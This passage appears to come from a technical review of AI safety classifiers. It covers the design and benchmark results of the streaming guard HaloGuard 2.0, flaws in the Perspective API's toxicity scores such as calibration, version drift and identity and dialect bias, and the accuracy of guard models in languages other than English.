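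A streaming guard has to judge a reply before the rest of it is available. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common weaknesses to this limitation, false alarms on sensitive but harmless text and poor performance against jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the guard checks each complete sentence before the application releases it. A complete sentence gives the guard more meaning to assess than a fragment does, and the reader waits only for the sentence to end.

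### HaloGuard 2.0

HaloGuard 2.0 is a streaming guard that anyone can download. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe how their company, Astroware AI, built it. It has only 0.8 billion parameters. If x is the user's prompt and r₁, …, rₜ are the tokens of the response so far, the guard calculates

pₜ = P(unsafe | x, r₁, …, rₜ).

The company built the classifier from a small language model by replacing the part that predicts words with a simple layer that outputs two probabilities, one for safe and one for unsafe. The classifier uses the prompt as context but does not score it.

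The training labels depend on the onset, the point where the response first becomes harmful. If a reply starts with 20 harmless tokens and turns into dangerous instructions at the 21st, the first 20 tokens get the label 0 and all later ones get 1. When a reply opens with a refusal but then gives the instructions anyway, the labels switch to 1 where the instructions begin. In the first round of training, errors within 16 tokens of such a switch counted five times as much as other errors, to teach the guard when to react.

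The guard stops the output at the first token t for which

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70.

If the scores are 0.10, 0.82, 0.30, 0.74 and 0.91, the output stops at the fifth token. The 0.82 doesn't stop it because the scores on either side are low. A guard with a single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the output at that isolated spike. Requiring a long run of high scores would prevent this, but the guard would then miss harmful answers of one or two words.

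#### The first version judged the prompt

Astroware AI trained the first version on about 479,000 responses, of which 145,000 were unsafe. Almost 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. This is typical of such data, because models that comply with a harmful request usually start answering immediately. But it means that a guard can do fairly well in training by classifying each response from the prompt alone.

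To test whether this had happened, the team made 332 pairs of responses. In each pair, both responses answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard correctly flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

The guard never flagged only the safe response in a pair. A guard that classified the responses poorly would sometimes have done so, and the team therefore concluded that this one was reacting to the prompt, which both responses shared. The timing supports this, since the median first flag on the unsafe responses came 40 tokens before the harm began.

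This makes reports of fast detection harder to interpret. For example, *PGuard* reports that when its probe detected an unsafe response, it did so within the first tenth of the response 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the probe is quick, most of those responses were harmful from the start, or the probe was responding to the prompt.

#### The correction

In its first attempt at a correction, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe responses to match. This halved the false-positive rate but reduced recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. The team then added matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses, but one model had written the safe responses and another the unsafe ones. The share of test pairs handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on public benchmarks improved by only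 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned, at least in part, to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

The final correction used 106,043 new responses. Each safe response had an unsafe twin from the same model, with similar vocabulary and length, and about half of the unsafe ones started harmlessly. The team trained a copy of the guard on these, then averaged every parameter of the original and the copy:

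θ(released) = ½ θ(original) + ½ θ(corrected).

Averaging was necessary because the corrected copy alone did worse on the benchmarks. It had learned to use the responses, but its scores for safe and unsafe text were closer together, so no single threshold separated them well. The averaged guard had a mean F1 of 83.6 on six benchmarks, up from 72.8, and made 38% fewer false alarms.

Averaging the two models weakened detection of harm that starts midway through a response. In an earlier round, the corrected copy caught 72.6% of such cases and the average caught only 47.6%, though the average had a higher F1 on the benchmarks (81.0 against 76.3). An operator that wants to stop replies that turn harmful midway might therefore prefer the corrected copy, despite its lower benchmark score. Lenin and colleagues do not give a matched-pair result for the released guard, so it is unclear how much of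 the original problem remains.

Even a correct flag comes slightly after the harmful content begins, so the reader may already have seen some of it before generation stops. The guard's policy also counts a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, so an operator that wants to catch insults needs another detector.

### Scores on English responses

The table compares HaloGuard 2.0 with Qwen3Guard-Gen (8 billion parameters), the version of Qwen3Guard that writes a verdict on the whole response, and with Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters). The first three columns of figures are F1 scores, and the last two are HaloGuard's error rates.

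| Benchmark (number of responses) | HaloGuard 2.0 | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Llama Guard 4 | HaloGuard false positives | HaloGuard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (400) | 96.4 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF (5,978) | 81.7 | 70.5 | 42.5 | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails (3,021) | 83.0 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| XSTest (446) | 85.4 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 (813) | 83.5 | 86.1 | 63.7 | 27.0% | 7.9% |
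| WildGuardTest (1,689) | 71.9 | 78.9 | 66.4 | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| Average F1, or pooled error rate | 83.6 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 14.3% | 19.5% |

HaloGuard's average is impressive for a guard that is a tenth of Qwen3Guard's size and has to decide before the response is finished. But it still misses about one harmful response in five, and its error rates vary widely between datasets even with the same thresholds. It flags more than a quarter of the safe responses in Aegis 2.0 and misses almost a third of the harmful ones in WildGuardTest. Responses can also be much harder to classify than prompts. Astroware AI's similar guard for prompts has an F1 of 95.9 on the prompts in WildGuardTest, while HaloGuard 2.0 has an F1 of 71.9 on the responses.

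These figures all come from developers of guard models. Astroware AI measured its own guard and copied the other scores from the Qwen team's report, so the figures for Llama Guard 4, a Meta product, come from a competitor. Liu and colleagues, university researchers, found a similar gap on five of the six benchmarks. In their tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 64.4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 81.3, with larger benchmarks counting for more.

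Astroware AI chose HaloGuard's two thresholds by trying many combinations on the six benchmarks themselves, which favours its own guard. To estimate by how much, the team chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, and the average F1 fell only slightly, to 83.3. The team had also designed the corrective training data around the guard's mistakes on these same benchmarks, though it screened out copies and near-copies of the test responses. Splitting the benchmarks does not remove this second advantage. The table uses Qwen3Guard's strict mode on every benchmark. The Qwen team's own averages are slightly higher because they use whichever mode did better on each benchmark.

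The tie between the two leading guards also depends heavily on SafeRLHF. Without it, Qwen3Guard-Gen would average 86.2 and HaloGuard 84.0. Different teams' SafeRLHF scores may not be comparable. *PGuard* reports an F1 of 90.9 on SafeRLHF for the same version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, 20 points higher than the Qwen team reports, and 82.7 on XSTest, where the Qwen team reports 92.1. The two teams probably used different selections of responses or different labels under the same benchmark name. Since Astroware AI did not run Qwen3Guard itself, HaloGuard's lead on SafeRLHF could be partly due to such a difference.

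Some apparent errors also come from the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and judged about two thirds to be genuine. In the rest, they thought the benchmark's label was wrong or its policy differed from theirs.

Nearly half of the responses in the six benchmarks are unsafe, far more than an ordinary application would produce. If only 1% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one flagged response in 19 would be unsafe. In practice, the false-positive rate should be lower, because benchmarks contain many safe responses about dangerous subjects. *PGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 0.5% of responses to harmless everyday instructions and 3.9% of harmless replies from real chatbot conversations.

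*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a neutral comparison by researchers who do not sell guards. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers on prompts and responses. The best specialised guards detected 93–96% of the harmful texts. The best general-purpose models did about as well when asked to act as guards, but general-purpose models typically took about five times as long. These detection rates are higher than HaloGuard's partly because the researchers aimed to use clear-cut examples.

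Their set of responses includes self-harm but leaves out hate speech. When they gave a model hateful statements, it tended to agree without adding anything harmful, which left little for a response guard to detect. An operator would still not want its chatbot to agree with a hateful statement, and this test doesn't measure how often a guard would block such a response.

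## What a toxicity score measures and how often it is wrong

Much of the evidence on toxic output relies on the toxicity score from Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017, during a surge of online abuse, and never charged for it. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will close it after December 31, 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

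Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. It was one of the systems tested in 83 of them. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter pretraining data. The remaining 18 were critiques. Most of the papers therefore used Perspective as a measuring tool, so any fault in it could affect their findings about other subjects.

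### What the number means

Jigsaw defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues doubt the second part. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations drew more replies than others. These findings show that readers react differently to the same text, but they don't refute the definition, since a person can leave one argument and keep scrolling. The definition also fits chatbots poorly, because a private reply to one user is not part of a discussion that others might leave.

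Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires both parts, but the people who labelled its training data were told that either was enough. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept than the one Jigsaw described to users. For example, a crude joke that everybody enjoys is toxic under the labelling instructions but not under the definition.

The score runs from 0 to 1, so it is easy to mistake for a probability. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

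P(toxic | score = s) = s.

In other words, 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are toxic. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so even a perfectly calibrated score would be correct only for that mixture. If the real share of toxic texts is π, then

odds that a text is toxic = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π),

assuming that the toxic and harmless texts each resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset. On a website where 1% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. Even a score of 0.99 gives only 50%.

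A higher score means that the classifier rates a text as more likely to be toxic, not as more severe, so a plain insult can outscore a subtle threat. Researchers usually turn the score into a verdict with a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found that researchers often don't report which threshold they used.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. The limit does not affect the 20-token continuations in *RealToxicityPrompts*, but a chatbot's reply could turn abusive in its third paragraph and still get a low score.

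### Old scores and new scores

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran the openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* through Perspective again for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). This time 11,676 of them counted as toxic, down from 21,744 in 2020. (The paper reports a 49% reduction, but these counts give 46%.) About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The texts were identical, so the difference came entirely from the classifier.

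Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change and the old version may have flagged too much. But it did not announce every update or let users choose a version. A researcher who compares a new language model's score with one published two years earlier may therefore be measuring a change in Perspective rather than a difference between the models.

This had already happened on HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models and kept the scores each model got when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' old output, only 13 models' scores changed, some by tiny amounts, but the scores were so close together that 24 positions in the toxicity ranking changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because the share of its output scored as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models roughly kept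 their places. Old scores are therefore unreliable for choosing between two middling models, but people can still use them to identify the ones that are clearly better.

Even for a method of making models less toxic that had been published only a few months earlier, rescoring lowered expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. The figures from Gehman and colleagues' 2020 experiments are likewise specific to the version of Perspective that produced them.

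### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Some developers remove text that Perspective flags from their pretraining data and then use Perspective again to measure how toxic the resulting model is, so any error in the filter is also an error in the test.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 openly abusive pages and 1,000 pages of implicit hate, and a classifier catches 90% of the first kind and 25% of the second (these numbers are invented). Filtering leaves 100 abusive pages and 750 implicitly hateful ones, so the number of harmful pages falls by 57.5%. Suppose the harmful output of a model trained on this corpus changes in the same proportions. If the same classifier grades the output, the number of texts it flags falls from 1,150 to about 278, or by 76%. The improvement looks bigger than it is because most of the remaining harm is implicit hate, which the classifier usually misses.

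If a toxicity classifier often mistakes a dialect for abuse, using it to filter training data removes a lot of harmless writing in that dialect. The model then learns less of the dialect and uses it less, so its toxicity score improves. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that this also makes the model worse at understanding the dialect's speakers, which the score doesn't measure.

Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on documents that Perspective had rated non-toxic, then used Perspective to grade the results, so their evaluation is circular. By that measure, the training halved the model's toxicity probability after harmless openings. The improvement is probably real, because Perspective is good at detecting open abuse, but its size is uncertain. Nobody has measured how much circularity has distorted published results in general, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge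 that their own case is qualitative. Human judges, or a classifier trained on independent labels, would avoid the problem.

### Identity terms, slurs and counter-speech

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments in the training data, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

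Other datasets make the same mistake easy to learn. In HateXplain, a collection of short online posts, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing ordinary words for marginalised groups as hate speech (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). A classifier that flagged every one of these sentences would be right for 85% of them, but it would also flag people in these groups who write about their own lives. Names of individuals can also change the score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a statement of hatred for Justin Timberlake has a toxicity score of 0.90, while the same statement about Rihanna scores 0.69.

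*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test that separates these mistakes. It consists of 3,728 short English texts, some hateful and some harmless, with the harmless ones written to differ as little as possible from hateful ones ("I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants", for example). The paper applies the test to Perspective's identity attack score, which is closer to a measure of hate speech than its general toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5.

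| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 0% |
| Implicit insults to a group | Hateful | 15% |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 2% |
| Neutral statements naming a group | Harmless | 16% |
| Positive statements naming a group | Harmless | 46% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 72% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 84% |
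| Hateful statements made harmless by negation | Harmless | 96% |

Overall, Perspective caught almost 90% of the hateful texts but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. When it flags counter-speech, meaning replies that object to hate, it penalises people for defending others. The same error could affect a chatbot that quotes a racist claim to explain why it is wrong.

Both false alarms and misses matter when judging a classifier. SiftNinja, another commercial service, handled 96% of the negated statements correctly, mainly because it hardly ever flagged anything, and it missed 91% of the hateful texts.

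The good result on swearing may not apply to all of Perspective's scores. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) summarises research in which Perspective had a high false-positive rate because it relied on surface patterns such as swearwords. An operator would need to check the specific score it plans to use.

### Dialect and the people who write the labels

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence on dialect bias. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English than other tweets. That same year, another team trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

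Part of the problem comes from the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect. A later study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels can therefore flag a group's ordinary speech and also miss abuse aimed at that group.

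Perspective has similar faults. In one study, it rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because the drag queens used friendly mock insults to cope with hostility. Outsiders can measure such disparities but can't explain them properly, since Jigsaw has not documented who its annotators were.

### Implicit hate

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested Perspective and four other commercial services in 2024 on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Perspective's results varied enormously:

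| Dataset | Content | False positives | Misses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit hate | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Real posts, implicit hate and stereotypes | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

Civil Comments is the easiest test for Perspective because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, released the dataset with labels based on its own definition of toxicity. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts, but it usually ranked them above the harmless ones (AUC 0.83), so a lower threshold would have caught many more. On HateXplain, Perspective ranked the texts much less accurately, and no threshold would have worked very well.

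Some of these errors are disagreements about the labels. Two of the researchers read a sample of the services' mistakes and judged that 13% of Perspective's false positives were hateful and 11% of its misses were not. Their agreement with each other was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues suggest that a score should reflect such disagreement instead of the classifier's confidence. A toxicity score of 0.6 might then mean that six people in ten would call the text toxic.

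Newer guard models miss much less implicit hate but still raise many false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues tested several systems on a selection of HateCheck's English texts. A list of offensive words flagged 53% of the harmless texts and missed 61% of the implicit hate. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmless texts and missed 9% of the implicit hate. PolyGuard, another guard model, missed less than 1% of the implicit hate but flagged 61% of the harmless texts. The test is a bit unfair to the guard models because they were built to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells moderation software based on a different approach.

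### A million replies

Suppose an application sends a million replies, 1,000 of them harmful, and checks each reply with a guard that wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless replies and misses 19.5% of harmful ones (HaloGuard 2.0's pooled rates on six benchmarks).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 805 | 195 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 142,857 | 856,143 | 999,000 |
| Total | 143,662 | 856,338 | 1,000,000 |

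With a base rate of π, precision is

π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate) = 805 / 143,662 ≈ 0.6%.

About one flagged reply in 178 is harmful. If a person spent 30 seconds on each flagged reply, checking them all would take almost 1,200 hours. Blocking flagged replies automatically would remove one harmless reply in seven. There are far too many flags, even though a flagged reply is more than five times as likely to be harmful as a random one.

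Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because benchmark builders choose harmless texts that are hard to classify, while most replies from a shoe shop's chatbot concern sizes and deliveries. *PGuard* reports a 0.5% false-positive rate for everyday instructions. At that rate, and with the same miss rate as before, there would be 4,995 false alarms and about 14% of flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%. The miss rate could also be higher or lower than the benchmark figure.

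### Perspective on real posts

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well classifiers perform at a realistic base rate. They took random samples of all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, and had three people label each sampled tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They compared classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A classifier that scores texts at random has an average precision equal to the base rate.

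On English texts, Perspective's average precision was 95% on HateCheck, 59% on a collection of academic datasets and 10% on the real tweets. Much of this drop occurs because hate is rarer in the real tweets. About 69% of HateCheck's texts are hateful, compared with 0.4% of the English tweets. An average precision of 10% on those tweets is still about 25 times better than chance, but it is far too low for automatic removal. Across the languages and countries in the study, catching more than 80% of hate would have required people to review at least 10% of all tweets.

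The alternatives mostly scored lower than Perspective. On the English tweets, Perspective scored 10.1%, the best open-source hate speech classifier 9.0%, and the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B 4.6%. On tweets from India, Perspective scored 43% and the next best system 13%. On tweets from Nigeria, Perspective scored 9% and another classifier 31%, but that classifier was trained with a definition of hate speech similar to the one in the test. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's general lead to Jigsaw's focus on real-world performance, whereas academic teams tend to concentrate on particular datasets.

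These numbers are less precise than they look because hateful tweets were rare, and the Kenyan sample contained only 31. The test also counted tweets that were offensive but not hateful, such as insults to an individual, as false alarms. Across the samples, these made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. An operator that wants to block all abuse would want to catch them.

### Replacing Perspective

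Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw made them easier to find by publishing training data and evaluations of its own bias, and by running a public competition to reduce that bias. Jigsaw researchers also proposed ways to measure bias without choosing a threshold, because that choice can drastically change the result (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than closed competitors. It was sometimes much better. In the 2024 tests, Perspective flagged 3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments, while a separate moderation service from Google flagged 58%.

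A successor should let users keep a fixed version, and there should be evidence that it measures what they want to measure. None of the main candidates fully meets these standards.

Detoxify is open source, so anyone can keep a copy that always gives the same text the same score. But its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits much of Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. They warn in its documentation that swearing is likely to raise the score regardless of the author's tone or intent, and that the classifier may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

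Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service is free and makes its users dependent on one company. Its model name ends in "latest", which allows OpenAI to change the model behind it, so a threshold that works well now may not work a few months later.

Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models that users can download and keep, and users can write their own definition of harm into the policy prompt. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that the definition then depends on whoever writes the policy, and that people rarely keep careful records of these prompts. The record-keeping seems fairly easy to fix by saving the model, policy and threshold together. It is harder to show that the guard follows the policy, because many guards can't follow a new one, and good results under one policy are little evidence that a guard will do well under another.

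For now, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers, along with human labels where possible. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. The archived scores will help researchers check old findings, but nobody can score a new model's output on the same scale unless Jigsaw releases the classifier.

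## Accuracy in languages other than English

Most languages have far less text than English for training a detector, and the amount varies widely. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison of detection methods by researchers at Meta, counts 605 million Russian documents in a large public collection of web text, but only 280,000 Amharic ones. Labelled text is even scarcer. The public test sets that the team used have 500 examples for Hebrew and about 1,500 for Amharic.

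### Three approaches

A multilingual encoder classifier works like an English one, but it first learns from unlabelled text in about a hundred languages. This training gives words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, whatever the language. If the classifier then learns from English labels that "idiot" is an insult, it will probably recognise the Spanish "idiota" too. Developers can therefore cover languages for which they have few or no labels.

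English labels are less useful for detecting insults that have no English counterpart. Dan and colleagues also report uneven performance across scripts, dialects and languages with little training text. One reason is that a tokenizer can split an unusually spelled word into tokens that carry little information about its meaning. The newer version of Perspective API avoids this by processing characters instead of tokens.

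Another approach is to translate the text into English and run an English classifier on it. *Translate, then Detect* compared this with classifying the original text directly. Operators usually have only direct classifiers that were not trained on text like their own. The best translation pipeline beat the best direct classifier of this kind in 13 of 16 languages. For seven languages, the team also had a direct classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test set, and translation beat it in only three.

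These counts compare the best of many combinations, chosen after the researchers had seen the results. An operator without labelled data can't choose that way. But when the researchers fixed the direct classifier in advance, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages. It helped most in languages with plenty of web text, where translation software is also better, so it is less useful in the languages where detection most needs improvement.

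Translating text into English before classifying it can hide abuse or make harmless text look abusive. The German insult "Du hast einen Vogel" means roughly "you're crazy", but its literal translation, "you have a bird", is harmless. In Swedish, a shoe shop's chatbot might say that size 42 is "slut", meaning sold out, and an English classifier could flag the reply if the translator left that word unchanged.

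Chat models used as translators also sometimes refuse to translate abuse, so the classifier receives a polite refusal instead of the insult. Extra training on translation made refusals rarer in the Meta team's tests, but it could make toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages.

The third approach is a multilingual guard model. PolyGuard is trained for 17 languages, and the Qwen team reports that Qwen3Guard covers 119. Both depend heavily on machine-translated English safety data, so translation errors can affect the guard even though it classifies text in its original language. *SingGuard* rechecks every translated training example because translation may weaken the harmful intent or change the correct label.

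A guard model isn't necessarily better than a smaller classifier. *Translate, then Detect* reports that ordinary toxicity classifiers generally beat general-purpose language models acting as judges, and did so in six of seven cases for text translated from low-resource languages.

### Mixed languages and other scripts

Many people switch languages within a sentence or write one language in the script of another. A Hindi speaker may write "aap kaise hain" ("how are you") in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. A word list in Devanagari will match nothing, and a translator may not identify the language. An encoder or guard model may have been trained on plenty of Hindi but little of it in this form. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that none of the examples used to train the multilingual HaloGuard mixes languages.

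Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, tested several guards on CSRT, a set of harmful requests that mix languages, and on MultiJail, where each request is in one language. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had an F1 of 77 on MultiJail and 56 on CSRT (on a scale of 0 to 100, as in the rest of this section). PolyGuard did about equally well on both, with 78 and 81. Language mixing may not explain all of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's drop, since the two sets may differ in other ways, but PolyGuard's result suggests that mixing languages doesn't always make a guard less accurate.

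### The same threshold in different languages

A detector can rank texts fairly well within each language and still give one language much higher scores. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern for German in Perspective API. In a random sample of about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median toxicity score was 0.075 in the three German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others.

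To check whether German speakers were simply ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed when they were translated the same way, which suggests that translation didn't soften the German tweets. A moderator using the German scores would have removed about four times as many tweets as one using the scores for the English translations.

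The pattern of scores also suggested a fault in the classifier. Just ten score values accounted for more than a tenth of all the German results, which would be very unlikely if the scores varied smoothly with the text. Letters such as "ä" and "ü" did not explain the pattern, because German tweets without them showed it too. The researchers also could not find particular words that explained it. They ran these tests in 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the German scores since.

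Like Perspective, an open multilingual toxicity classifier tested by Sabadin and colleagues has this problem. Its typical score for harmless but difficult texts was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would produce far more false alarms in Portuguese than in French. An operator can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each language, but that requires labelled examples in each one. Separate thresholds also don't help when a classifier scores harmless text higher than harmful text.

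### PolyGuardPrompts

PolyGuardPrompts is one of the main tests of multilingual guard models. It has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, and 16.6% of the responses are labelled harmful. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the benchmark draws on natural multilingual conversations and an English safety dataset, which the benchmark's developers translated by machine and had people check.

Lenin and colleagues report these average F1 scores for responses. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly is their multilingual guard, a separate model from the English HaloGuard 2.0.

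| Guard | Parameters | Average response F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 0.8 billion | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4 billion | 78.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 8 billion | 75.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 53.4 |

HaloGuard's F1 varied widely by language. It was 88.4 in Spanish, 87.1 in English and 82.7 in Arabic, but 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi.

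| Language | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2 |

Each language has about 284 harmful responses, so the guard missed around 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. It also raised about 180 false alarms in Hindi, so only 55% of the Hindi responses it flagged were harmful, compared with 80% in English.

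HaloGuard's lead over the other guards is probably smaller than it looks. Its first version had an average F1 of 64.9, lower than any Qwen3Guard model. Astroware AI then wrote corrective training examples based on the guard's mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts itself. The original training data shared no prompt and response pair with the test, but the corrective examples targeted the test's difficulties.

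A comparison with WildGuardTest gives another reason for doubt. This English benchmark comes from the same dataset as the English part of PolyGuardPrompts and has almost the same number of responses and share of harmful ones, so the two probably overlap a lot. The English HaloGuard missed 30% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, while the multilingual one missed under 5% in the English part of PolyGuardPrompts. Training on 16 more languages is unlikely to have improved HaloGuard's performance in English that much.

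Scores also vary with who runs the test. Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of 71 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 57 for PolyGuard-Qwen on the PolyGuardPrompts responses, well below the figures in the table. The best existing guard in their comparison was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which scored 75.

The multilingual HaloGuard has another weakness as a streaming guard, because its multilingual training data does not mark where the harm begins in a response. Training therefore treated every harmful response as harmful from the first token. The English guard had learned to judge the prompt when it was trained on data with nearly the same problem. PolyGuardPrompts scores don't measure whether the multilingual guard stops a reply at the right moment.

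### What a translated test leaves out

Translation lets researchers test a guard model on the same conversations in 17 languages, so they can compare scores without one language having easier questions. But it also limits the test to what the original writers thought to include. An English speaker writing harmful requests for a test is unlikely to think of caste insults, a slur for a neighbouring region or a coded phrase from a local election. Translated sentences also tend to be closer to the standard language than what people type. A guard model that scores well on translated Hindi can therefore still fail on the Hindi its users write.

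Poor translation can also change what a test measures. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test in which a model reproduced song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba. The model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all, so it only appeared to comply better with copyright rules in that language. In another category, the test gave an unsafe rate of 24% for Yoruba, based on six responses that a guard model had labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker had checked.

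Researchers can sometimes rule out translation errors as the main explanation for differences between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures how the downsides of safety training vary between languages, checked its translated test questions using two automatic quality scores, native speakers and translation back into English. Translation quality varied too little between the six languages to explain the differences it found. But even accurately translated questions keep the subjects chosen for the English versions.

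Safety tests in other languages can adapt the subject of each prompt as well as translate its words. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English prompts with direct translations and culturally localised versions. On one set, translated prompts led four models to give harmful answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Elsewhere, the direction of the differences depended on the model, so an operator can't apply a standard correction to English results. A guard model judged the answers, so the ratios may also reflect how accurate that model is in each language.

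RTP-LX, a multilingual successor to RealToxicityPrompts, covers 28 languages. People rewrote the prompts to suit each culture instead of translating them literally. Native speakers labelled harms including insults, identity attacks and microaggressions (small, often indirect slights). According to Sabadin and colleagues, its main finding is that language models used as judges struggle with harm that depends on context, particularly microaggressions and bias.

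Guards can still get high scores on RTP-LX. When Zhao and colleagues tested guards on its prompts, PolyGuard had an F1 of 96, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had 79, and Llama Guard 4 had 57. These scores are little indication of how well a guard detects dangerous advice, because RTP-LX concerns toxic language. Lenin and colleagues left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because their guard does not check for rudeness.

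### A test with natively written cases

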